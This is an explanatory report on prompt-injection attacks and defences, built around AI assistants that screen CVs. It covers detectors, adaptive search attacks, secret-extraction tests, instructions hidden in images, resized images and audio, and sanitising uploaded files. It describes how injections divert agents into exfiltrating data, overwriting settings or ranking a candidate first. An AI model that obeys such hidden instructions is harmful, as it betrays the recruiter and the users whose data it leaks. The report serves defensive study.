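DataSentinel checks a document, such as a CV, with a separate detector model before the real system uses it. The detector is instructed to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the document. If it repeats the key, the software treats the CV as safe. If it doesn't, the CV has presumably diverted it, and the software flags the file. DataSentinel trains the detector to be especially easy for injections to divert, including injections designed to evade it. To succeed, an attack must redirect the real system but still let the detector repeat the key.

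MELON runs the agent twice. The first run uses the user's actual request, and MELON records the tool calls. In the second run, MELON replaces the request with a harmless one, such as summarising the material the tools returned. Suppose the recruiter asks for a ranking and a CV contains a hidden instruction to book an interview. If the agent tries to book that interview in both runs, the instruction probably came from the CV, since the second request was only for a summary. MELON flags the material.

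The second run adds computation to every task. MELON also misses any injection that takes effect only when the model is doing the user's real task, because the tool calls in the two runs won't match.

### Nine configurations against a persistent attacker

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) compared nine configurations of simple guardrails in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave a chatbot three secrets in its standing instructions, including an authentication token, and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

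The attacker sent ten messages per round. It began by choosing at random from more than 40 strategies. In later rounds, it reworked its best attempts, used information from the chatbot's refusals, and tried strategies it had neglected. A scoring program gave each reply 0.30 for every secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's hidden name, and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the instructions. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a critical leak.

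| Configuration | What it adds | Result of the long test |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | Full disclosure by round 9 |
| Input screening | Pattern rules followed by a model-based classifier | Critical leak at round 39 |
| Security directives | Rules such as never revealing credentials | Critical leak at round 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags around the user's message | Critical leak at round 84 |
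| Priority labels | A higher stated priority for the developer's instructions | Critical leak at round 247 |
| Sandwich | Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Critical leak at round 277 |
| Output filter | Software that blocks replies containing text from the instructions | No recorded leak in three tests of 500 rounds |
| All combined | Every measure above | No recorded leak in three tests of 500 rounds |
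| All except the output filter | Every measure but the filter | 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, with a top score of 0.10 |

A short test would have missed most of this. The sandwich defence's worst leak scored 0.05 after 25 rounds, but one scored 0.95 after 277 rounds. In the defences that eventually failed, leak scores stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped suddenly.

The table shows that no exact copies of text from the instructions got past a filter designed to block them, which is a narrower result than the paper's claim that output filtering "held". The scoring program also looks for exact copies. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter could have let the reply through and the program could have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both rely on exact matching, but they still describe the result as zero leaks in 15,000 attacks.

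The filter is still useful when an operator knows exactly which strings must not appear in a reply. It does not prevent a manipulated CV score or an unwanted email, because neither has to contain a secret.

These injections were also typed directly by a user, so the defences might rank differently against injections in documents. Two of the paper's names for defences could also mislead. Its "instruction hierarchy" consists only of priority labels in the prompt, without the training that Wallace and colleagues proposed. Its sandwich defence repeats security rules, whereas the version described earlier repeats the user's request. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

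Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their usual safety settings on and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, when it revealed all three secrets in a single reply. A copy of each model carried out the attacks on it, so Claude may have resisted better, attacked less effectively, or both.

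### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the most extensive test of published defences. They released their results in October 2025 and published the paper at the academic conference USENIX Security 2026. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

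The team tested ten of the 12 defences against prompt injection: spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ, Meta SecAlign, the four detectors, DataSentinel and MELON. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on attacks. The team's adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against each.

All of the attacks repeated a cycle of proposing an injection, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The team carried this out in four ways:

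- A gradient-based attack, which the team used only against RPO, calculated which changes to the attack's tokens were most likely to help.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding its successes.
- A search attack had Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on earlier attempts, while a second model rated how close each had come to succeeding.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

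The search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated errands. It had up to 800 tries per scenario and succeeded if any of them worked. The table gives results for two of the models tested. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
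|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Meta SecAlign isn't in the table because it is itself a language model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, according to its developers, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

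In one experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence. When the attacking model was given a full description of MELON, it soon wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case the team tried. Against DataSentinel, the attack had to make the system perform the attacker's text-classification task instead of the intended one, without triggering the hidden test. The system performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it did without a defence.

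People were better attackers than the search program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd with one program, but the best individual who attempted all 29 also did slightly better than the program, at 75%. Participants found 265 successful injections against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

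The successful injections often looked like ordinary business text. Many presented the attacker's goal as a procedure the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. A detector that flagged all such text would also flag much genuine correspondence. PIGuard and Protect AI already flagged so much harmless text that Gemini completed only 39% of harmless tasks with either in place, down from 74% without a detector.

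### How much an attacker needs to know

The high success rates show that an attacker can defeat these defences given enough tries and feedback. They are not estimates of how often an injected CV would succeed, because a candidate who sends one CV to a recruiter gets no such feedback. In every test, the search program had access to what the agent did, and in the tests of detectors it also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

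However, a candidate might be able to practise the attack elsewhere. Anyone can download Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard, and they may be able to sign up for the same commercial assistant the recruiter uses. Many of the attacks also needed far fewer than 800 tries. Against Gemini, the median number of tries before a success was 13 with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Some combinations of model and defence do take more work to attack, and the median for GPT-5 Mini with MELON was 110.

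Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching add no robustness. Their results support this for Gemini and Llama, but spotlighting reduced the search attack's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They note that results vary a lot between runs and expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too. Until someone shows that, it seems fairer to say that spotlighting's value depends on the model.

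The competition results also depend on whether one counts scenarios or attempts. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. A determined group still got through, but MELON would have stopped most individual attempts. Some other comparisons look odd. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because of differences in who was attacking and how hard they tried.

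The paper doesn't rank the 12 defences. The team used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, and mostly tested each defence on its own. The paper reports that attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but the experiments weren't designed to measure how much protection several layers provide.

Other teams have also found that adaptive attacks often get past defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight indirect-injection defences more than half the time. A study by He and colleagues tested seven older defences against six adaptive attacks on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time on average with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence.

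Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend keeping detectors as part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web repeat a few crude templates, which a detector should handle well. But an operator should check that a particular detector does so, because results vary widely. On Gemini, PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard reduced it only to 26%.

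### Judging an action by the user's task

Several newer defences check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, and give less weight to whether a document looks suspicious. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the recruiter typed. If the recruiter asked for a ranking and the assistant is about to send an email, that mismatch reveals a problem even when the CV looks innocent.

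*ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to analyse the user's request, look for conflicting instructions in the material it reads, and then continue with the original task. A separate judge model scores different lines of reasoning, and the system follows the highest-scoring one. Li and colleagues report that this balances security and usefulness better than the other methods they compared.

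He and colleagues call their version RETA, short for "reasoning-enabled task alignment". Before each action, the model writes out its reasoning. It should identify any attempt in the latest material to divert it from the user's task, and show that its planned tool calls depend only on that task, not on instructions in the material.

Training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model writes injections against an undefended copy of the model. To keep it from repeating one successful trick, the researchers maintain a dictionary of attack strategies and reward injections that the dictionary doesn't explain well. A judge model gives each injection an explanation score, s, from 1 to 5, and the reward for novelty is

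1 − (s − 1)/4

so a completely familiar strategy earns nothing and an unexplained one earns 1. Success earns a separate and larger reward. The dictionary is updated every 50 steps, after which strategies added to it earn less.

In the second stage, the model that will be deployed is trained against the successful injections. It receives one reward for not carrying out the attacker's task, another for completing the user's task, and a smaller one for reasoning that meets the two conditions. Without the reward for completing the user's task, the model could avoid every attack by refusing to do anything.

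The researchers trained RETA on simulated shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, then tested it on AgentDojo's banking, travel, workplace and chat tasks. The six adaptive attacks included a version of the search used by Nasr and colleagues. With RETA, the attacks' average success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. The search attack was the most successful against RETA, at 7.5% on Qwen and 5% on Llama.

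In an experiment on Qwen3-4B that compared versions of the training, the search attack succeeded in 50% of cases when the model had trained only on fixed attacks, 17.5% when it had trained on the more varied injections from the first stage, and 7.5% when it had trained with the full method, including the reasoning.

RETA's low percentages can't be compared directly with the rates of 90% and higher in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Because adaptive attacks are expensive, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases per model, so 7.5% means three successes. The adaptive attacks also seem to have been rather weak. He and colleagues selected cases in which at least one of six fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended model. Trying those six in turn should therefore have worked in nearly every case, yet the adaptive attacks averaged only 32.1% and 14.2% against the undefended model.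 The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

RETA also makes models less useful. With RETA, Qwen3-4B completed 55.8% of users' tasks during adaptive attacks, slightly fewer than the undefended model and well below the 69.2% for Meta SecAlign. Without an attack, it completed 60.8%, compared with 61.9% for the undefended model. Writing out the reasoning also makes each task slower and more expensive.

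He and colleagues examined the remaining failures and found two common problems. In some successful attacks, the model correctly described the injected task as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. In other cases, it refused to use information that the user's task required, such as a detail found only in a document. The second problem is probably worse for open-ended requests like those in *AutoDojo*, because the request alone doesn't determine which tool calls are needed.

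So far, the only published attacks on RETA seem to be those its developers ran. The developers have released their evaluation code, so other researchers can try stronger attacks, larger models and longer interactions. Meta SecAlign also looked strong in its developers' tests, which used fixed attacks, until outsiders tried adaptive ones.

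## How are images and audio screened for hidden instructions?

A candidate can send a CV as a scan or photograph, and an assistant built on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can read it directly. An encoder turns regions of the picture into lists of numbers, which the model processes alongside the embeddings of the recruiter's request. Words in the picture can therefore affect the reply without being converted into text that a classifier such as PIGuard could check. The same is true of words in a recording when a model takes in sound directly.

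### What an injected image looks like

The simplest injection is a readable line of text on the image, which a recruiter might notice. An attacker can also make the line so faint that it nearly blends into the page, and it can still work on some models. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested injected lines at progressively lower contrast. At the faintest setting, the success rate for triggering a tool call fell from 47% to zero against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

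An image can carry an injection without containing any words, so software that searches it for text won't find the injection. An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can calculate small changes to many pixels that push the model towards a chosen reply. But these changes usually fail on a different model. Chen and colleagues tested three methods that calculate the changes on publicly available models and then use the altered image against another one. Two never succeeded, and the third triggered the intended tool call in at most 10% of cases.

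Text can also appear only when software shrinks the picture. Many applications shrink large images before passing them to the model, and shrinking merges several pixels into one. An attacker can arrange the pixels so that the full-size picture looks ordinary to the recruiter, but the merged pixels form letters in the copy the model receives.

### Harmful pictures and innocuous instructions

Many companies already screen uploaded images, but usually for harmful content rather than hidden instructions. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories that two widely used guard models can report. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and sexual content. LLaVA Guard has nine, such as weapons, nudity and animal cruelty. Neither list has a category for instructions aimed at an AI system. A third guard, ShieldVLM, looks for toxic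 meaning in the combination of a picture and its accompanying text. Shi and colleagues group OpenAI's moderation service with these content checkers.

A scanned CV with a line telling the assistant to book an interview contains no violence or nudity, so a guard that screens for harmful content can correctly classify it as safe. The guard might catch some injections by accident, since Llama Guard's privacy category covers sensitive personal information and an injection may include a request for it. Operators can often change the categories, but adding "prompt injection" doesn't ensure that the guard can detect it. Buyers of cloud image moderation should check that its documented categories include injected instructions before relying on it to block them.

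Other tools are designed to detect injections in images. SnapGuard is meant for screenshots that web agents read, MPIDetector for images and text in general, and ScaleGuard for text that appears after an image is resized.

### When the guard blocks honest users

Attackers can also target the content guard itself. Shi and colleagues altered harmless pictures so that guards would reject them. An attacker could post such pictures on a public site, where people would download them for use in ordinary requests. The service would then refuse those requests, even though nobody had attacked its main model.

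The researchers took 200 everyday pictures and changed each colour value by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255. They paired each picture with ten plausible requests, such as edits or questions about its contents, none of which they had used to calculate the changes. They replaced any request that a guard flagged when paired with the unaltered picture, so that nearly every alarm would come from the alteration. The four guards flagged 70% to 86% of the requests, depending on the guard, the picture collection and the size of the change.

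The attacker could also choose which violation category the guards assigned. In a test of four categories, including violent crime and sexual content, the guards assigned the chosen one in 77% to 81% of cases. A service that suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore suspend people for sharing harmless images, such as a photograph of a van.

Simple image processing helped only a little. With the smaller changes, Llama Guard 3 Vision's false alarm rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression, 67% after blurring and 61.4% after averaging neighbouring pixels.

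The attack requires the guard's weights, and pictures tuned to one guard triggered another in fewer than 4% of cases, so companies that use a downloadable guard are the most exposed. They could block a user only if a second, different guard also flags the picture, but this would let through any harmful picture that only one of the two detects. Sending flagged pictures to a reviewer avoids that trade-off but takes staff time.

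### *Repeat-After-Me*

For some time, text in images seemed a weak way to attack the best commercial models, because they read it well but often treat it as part of the document rather than as instructions. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether a persistent attacker could do better.

In the main experiments, the attacker controls only one image and cannot change the model's standing instructions, tools or chat history. The user asks a specific question about a scanned document. The attacker has no access to the model's weights but knows the user's question, can submit images and read the replies. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, revises the injected line for up to 50 rounds of 32 versions each, or up to 1,600 attempts per case.

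The researchers tried to make the model do two things, each in 100 cases. The first was to disclose a private detail that its standing instructions told it to protect, about an invented user. The second was to produce a particular tool call, with the exact tool name and details. A description of the action, or a call with one wrong detail, counted as a failure.

The attack produced the tool call in 47% of cases with Claude Opus 4.7, 47% with GPT-5.5 and 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 85% to 100% of cases with three models whose weights are public. It extracted private details in at least 90% of cases on the commercial models and 82% on the others. On the commercial models, earlier methods succeeded in at most 18% of cases for tool calls and 1% for private details.

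Much of this improvement comes from the rounds of revision. Without them, the new method triggered the tool call in only 6% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and an earlier single-attempt method reached 9% on GPT-5.5. On Gemini, however, the new method reached 75% before any revision.

Chen and colleagues tested how injections perform when the attacker can't keep revising them by moving finished ones to a different document with a different question. The injections succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Injections tuned on Claude succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Tuning on a different model is therefore less effective than tuning on the target, but it still works often enough to matter.

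The team also simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a public chat channel. The agent's instructions included a warning about injections and marked outsiders' messages as untrusted. The team tried to make the agent overwrite a settings file that it loads each time it starts. Text alone succeeded in none of 100 cases with GPT-5.5 and in 32 with Gemini. Text combined with an image succeeded in 90 cases with GPT-5.5 and all 100 with Gemini. The researchers then used one of these images to make a real OpenClaw agent run a harmful script. This was their own demonstration, but it shows that one image can change an agent's behaviour in later sessions.

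In all these tests, the image was part of the user's message, as it would be if the recruiter attached it. Chen and colleagues did not test images fetched by a tool, but they expect the attack to work less well on them because developers train models to give tool results less authority than user messages.

### Simple defences against injected images

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences against the injections that trigger tool calls. The table gives the attack success rate for each.

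| Defence | What it does | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Image-As-Data | Tells the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tool-Suppress | Tells the model to use tools only when the user's own message requires it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | Saves the image at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
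| Downsample-Upsample | Halves the resolution, then restores the original size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered OCR | Adds a copy of the image's text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR + Warning | Also tells the model to ignore instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered OCR + Sandwich | Adds all the image's text, with a warning before and after it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

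Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the writing in a picture into ordinary text, which the text guardrails can then check. In these tests, the model still received the original picture along with the extracted text, so an injection removed from the text still reached the model in the picture. This probably explains why Filtered OCR alone helped so little. The tests therefore don't show what would happen if a company blocked every image whose extracted text looked suspicious, or passed on only the text.

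The same defence could work well on one model and barely at all on another. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini. Tool-Suppress worked well on Gemini but poorly on GPT-5.5, even though its warning described the style of injection used in the test. Operators need to test the defences in this table on the model they use before choosing one, and may have to test again when the provider updates that model.

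These percentages probably also overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers tuned each injection against the undefended model and did not adapt it to the defences. Nasr and colleagues found that text defences with similar results can become much less effective once the attacker adapts. The comparison also does not measure delay or accuracy on ordinary documents, although lower resolution can make small print unreadable and a separate OCR model adds a step to every upload.

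### A model that looks for injections

A company can also have another vision-language model inspect each image first. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, October 2026) gives a general-purpose model instructions for examining an upload and four worked examples, two harmless and two malicious. The model explains what it finds and classifies the upload as benign, suspicious or malicious. The software treats "suspicious" as an alarm. The method needs no additional training, so it works with a rented model.

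Besides testing text, Li and Li tested three models on 2,000 attack images, including fake pop-ups, malicious posts and altered pictures. A separate set contained 500 screenshots from WebInject, an attack that hides its signal in visual noise instead of readable words. For these screenshots, Li and Li wrote instructions that make the model examine the noise first, then the words, and then compare the two.

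| Model used as the detector | Attack images caught | WebInject caught, general instructions | WebInject caught, special instructions | Malicious texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.9% | 66.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 25% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 96.9% | 11.8% | 83.4% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 10.2% | 67.0% | 85.7% | 25% |

None of the three models flagged any of the 1,072 harmless images, but 1,000 of these were yoga photographs, which have little in common with a scanned CV. The other 72 came from a collection made for training injection classifiers and are more informative. Still, finding no false alarms among 72 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, or 40,000 false alarms per million harmless uploads. The results for text also give reason for caution, since two of the models flagged a quarter of the harmless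 texts, and a scanned page is mostly text.

Li and Li argue that a reasoning model would recognise a lecture slide about prompt injection as harmless, while a keyword filter would flag it. That is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration and don't report testing any such slides.

The WebInject result has a similar weakness, because the special instructions describe the tested attack rather closely. They tell the model to look for greenish grain and say that genuine websites usually have flat, clean colours. The harmless pictures came from the same 1,072 images, not from a collection of ordinary web pages, so the zero false alarms may not hold for heavily compressed screenshots. The large drop without the special instructions suggests that the detector could miss a kind of visual noise that its instructions don't describe.

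Li and Li tested a much simpler method that extracts text by OCR and searches it for a list of suspicious phrases. It caught 88.3% of attacks without a false alarm, slightly more than MPIDetector did with Qwen. The comparison is not entirely clear, because the paper reports 58 missed attacks, but 11.7% of 2,000 would be about 234. Li and Li may have used a smaller set for this method. Like a pattern list for text, the method is a reasonable first check against crude injections.

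A reimplementation of SnapGuard that used two fixed limits on visual noise flagged every WebInject image and every harmless one, which makes it useless to an operator. SnapGuard's developers might get better results with other settings.

Li and Li list delay and added computation as limitations but measure neither. They also did not test MPIDetector against adaptive attacks. The detector is itself a model that reads the attacker's image, so an attacker could try to write an injection that makes it return "benign" and also diverts the assistant.

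### The resizing problem

All these checks can fail if the software inspects one version of a picture and the model receives another. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits showed that this happens in real products. Its researchers uploaded an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the software shrank the picture, hidden text appeared, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. A connected service approved every tool call by default without asking the user, and the program showed no preview of the smaller image.

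Trail of Bits used the same method to inject instructions into Google's Vertex AI Studio, the Gemini website, Google Assistant, Genspark and other products. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model worked from the reduced one. Trail of Bits did not publish success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack is possible in these products but not how reliable it is.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how attack success depends on how much an image is shrunk. They made 300 images, each 512 pixels square, and asked four commercial models to describe them at full size and after shrinking. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden text only in the smaller version. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.6% at 336.

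A picture 64 pixels wide is a thumbnail, so the highest figure applies to an extreme case. But the researchers designed the pictures for that size and reused them at the others, so the decline shows that these particular pictures stop working when the reduction is milder. An attacker who knows a product's exact settings can design pictures for them, as Trail of Bits did. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87% to 91% for a resizing attack that adapts to the target system.

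A model can also read hidden text without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues placed their pictures on web pages, agents took an action that served the attacker in 4% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.67% with GPT-4o. Even with the comparison pictures, the rates were 2.33% and 1.67%.

Five kinds of image processing, including recompression and blurring, barely changed the success rate of an attack on a small open model. The attack succeeded in 68% of cases without a defence and in 67% to 69% after processing. ScaleGuard, a defence built after these tests, extracts text from the full-size picture and from nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three shrinking methods. It rejects the picture if text that is absent at full size repeatedly appears in the smaller versions.

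On 70 new attack pictures, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round to adapt. On 40 further pictures, the adapted attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases without ScaleGuard and 15% with it. One round is a mild test compared with the hundreds of attempts in *Repeat-After-Me*. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 2%. ScaleGuard must examine each upload ten times, and the researchers did not report how long that takes.

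Trail of Bits recommends the simpler remedy of limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. If an application must shrink images, the company advises showing users the version the model receives. An OCR filter should also scan that version, since hidden text may appear only after the image is shrunk. Trail of Bits also advises requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call, which would help even if every filter fails.

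### Instructions in sound

A recruiter might also ask an assistant to summarise a recorded interview. Older systems transcribe the speech and pass the transcript to a language model, so the operator can screen it like any other document. Newer audio-language models process the sound directly. This makes them faster and lets them use tone and background noise, but it leaves no transcript for a text filter to check.

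The best recent evidence comes from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks on 13 models. The attacker didn't know what the user would ask and could change only the recording, in ways that sounded like natural echo. The attacks caused six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request and misusing tools. Their average success rates were between 79% and 96% on requests they had not been tuned to.

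The attacker needed the weights of the model or of a closely related one. Many developers publish their audio models, which makes this condition easier to meet than it sounds. Chen, Wang and colleagues also used recordings made on their own computers to attack commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. The agents ran sensitive searches, downloaded files from a source the attacker controlled and emailed out user information. The researchers reported the flaws to both companies.

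There is little evidence on audio. Chen, Wang and colleagues knew of only one earlier study in which a third party hid instructions in a recording, and it covered a few examples on two models. No test of audio defences compares detection rates and false alarms across several methods, as the image tests above do. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, suggested that the conversions software applies to audio could also create injections.

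Until better tests exist, an operator who needs only the words of a recording can use the older method of transcribing it with a separate speech recogniser and giving the model only the transcript. Transcription may remove an alteration tuned to one audio-language model, though attackers can also tune recordings to fool speech recognisers. Instructions spoken aloud will appear in the transcript, where the text guardrails may catch them.

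## How can an uploaded document be made safer for a model to read?

A recruiter who opens a CV sees its pages, but an assistant usually receives text that software has extracted from the file. That text can include lines that don't show on the page, so an instruction can reach the model without the recruiter seeing it. An operator can catch many of these hidden instructions with an upload gate, software that checks each file, removes whatever the task doesn't need, and compares the extracted text with the visible page. These checks don't catch instructions that are visible on the page, so some researchers have tried to weaken those by giving the model a picture of the text.

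### Checking and cleaning the file

The upload software should first identify a file's type from its contents, which in most formats begin with a distinctive sequence of bytes, because the uploader can change the filename extension. It can then refuse any file whose extension doesn't match its contents, or whose type isn't on a short list such as PDF and Word. A Word document is a compressed bundle of smaller files, so the software also has to look inside and limit how large the bundle may become when it expands. An attacker can still construct a file that is valid in two formats at once, which two programs may read differently. A genuine PDF can also contain an injection, so these checks mainly protect the software that handles the file.

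Isolated parsing has the same limit. Software that reads complicated formats has a long history of security flaws, and a malicious file may use one to take control of the program that opens it. The gate should run the parser in a closed environment with no network connection, no passwords and no access to other people's files. This restricts what a hostile file can do to the company's computers, but the text the parser extracts will still include the hidden line.

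Some files contain active content, which does something when a person opens the file, such as macros (small programs) in Office documents, scripts in PDFs, and pictures that load from an outside server. A document such as a CV needs none of these. Deleting dangerous parts one at a time can miss some, so it is safer to build a new file and copy across only the text, layout and pictures. Security vendors call this method content disarm and reconstruction. It can break digital signatures and fillable forms, and it copies hidden text along with the rest, including any injected instructions.

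Files also carry text outside the page. A Word document may hold comments, passages deleted while change tracking was on, and metadata such as a title and keywords. PDFs have notes and metadata too, and pictures in either format can have written descriptions for blind readers. Some extraction software passes this material to the model and some ignores it, so an operator has to check what a particular product does. When screening CVs, the gate can drop comments and metadata. A lawyer reviewing a contract may need the comments, so the gate can pass them on separately, labeled as comments. The label identifies the source of the text, but the text is still untrusted.

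### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some invisible characters. Some control how neighbouring letters join, and others set the direction of the text. Another set, called tag characters, is an invisible copy of the ordinary English alphabet, now used mainly in a few flag emoji. A model can receive an instruction written in tag characters even though the recruiter sees nothing. An attacker can also place invisible characters inside ordinary words so that a pattern list no longer matches them.

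Normalisation converts different versions of a character to a single standard one. NFKC, a common form, turns the wide Latin letters found in Japanese text into ordinary ones. It leaves tag characters and zero-width characters in place, so the gate has to remove those separately. Removing every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because Persian and several Indian scripts need some of them to display words correctly. The gate can instead delete tag characters outside flag emoji and keep joining characters only where the script needs them.

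NFKC also doesn't change lookalike letters. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same but have different Unicode numbers, and converting one to the other would corrupt a Russian candidate's name. The gate can instead flag words that mix the two alphabets. None of these steps affects an instruction written in ordinary letters, whether or not a person can see it.

### Comparing the text with the page

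White text on a white background is the most common way to hide a prompt in a document, according to *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025). Hidden text may also be too small to read, beyond the edge of the page, behind a picture, or in a layer that is switched off. A doctored font can display harmless words while the underlying characters spell out an instruction. A check that has a separate rule for each method will miss new methods.

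PhantomLint, the tool Murray built, avoids this by checking whether the words in the file appear on the page:

1. It splits the document's text into blocks and looks in each for wording similar to ten phrases that are typical of hidden prompts.
2. Where it finds a match, it draws that part of the page as an image and reads the image with OCR.
3. It lists the words that are in the file but not in the OCR result. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, the tool reports a hidden prompt.

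A rule that deletes all invisible text would also delete the invisible text layer that many scanners add to make pages searchable, leaving a scanned CV with no machine-readable text. PhantomLint's comparison does not flag this layer because the same words are visible in the scan.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 26 purpose-made documents, covering nine ways of hiding text, and on 113 real documents that contained hidden prompts. It found the prompt in every one. Sixty-five of the real documents were CVs, nearly all with hidden instructions to recommend the candidate or do something similar. On 3,257 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, the tool raised three alarms, all false and all caused by OCR errors. If harmless CVs trigger false alarms at the same rate (0.092%), a million of them would produce about 920. A reviewer could settle most of these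 alarms quickly because the tool marks the suspect passage.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for stock phrases similar to those on the tool's own list. Hidden text that doesn't resemble the list never reaches the OCR step. ICML's organisers had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none in the published versions. The papers' authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them. An operator could run the comparison on all of a document's text, but that would take longer and cause more false alarms from OCR errors. PhantomLint already took an average of 68 seconds per research paper on a 2021 laptop, and 44 seconds on the collection of real documents, many of them short CVs.

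A simpler option is to discard the file's own text and give the model only what OCR reads from the rendered page. The gate then doesn't have to detect hidden text, because most of it never reaches the model. However, OCR introduces errors and doesn't always read the same text a person would. Murray found that it could read letters one shade away from white, and had to blur low-contrast areas so that it would miss text a person would miss.

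Six of the real documents had an instruction in plain view, and PhantomLint correctly ignored them because nothing in them was hidden. A job candidate can openly write, perhaps in small grey type at the foot of page two, that automated screening systems should rank the application first. The recruiter could see this line but may not read it, because the assistant screens hundreds of CVs so that the recruiter doesn't have to read them all.

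### Hidden instructions to peer reviewers

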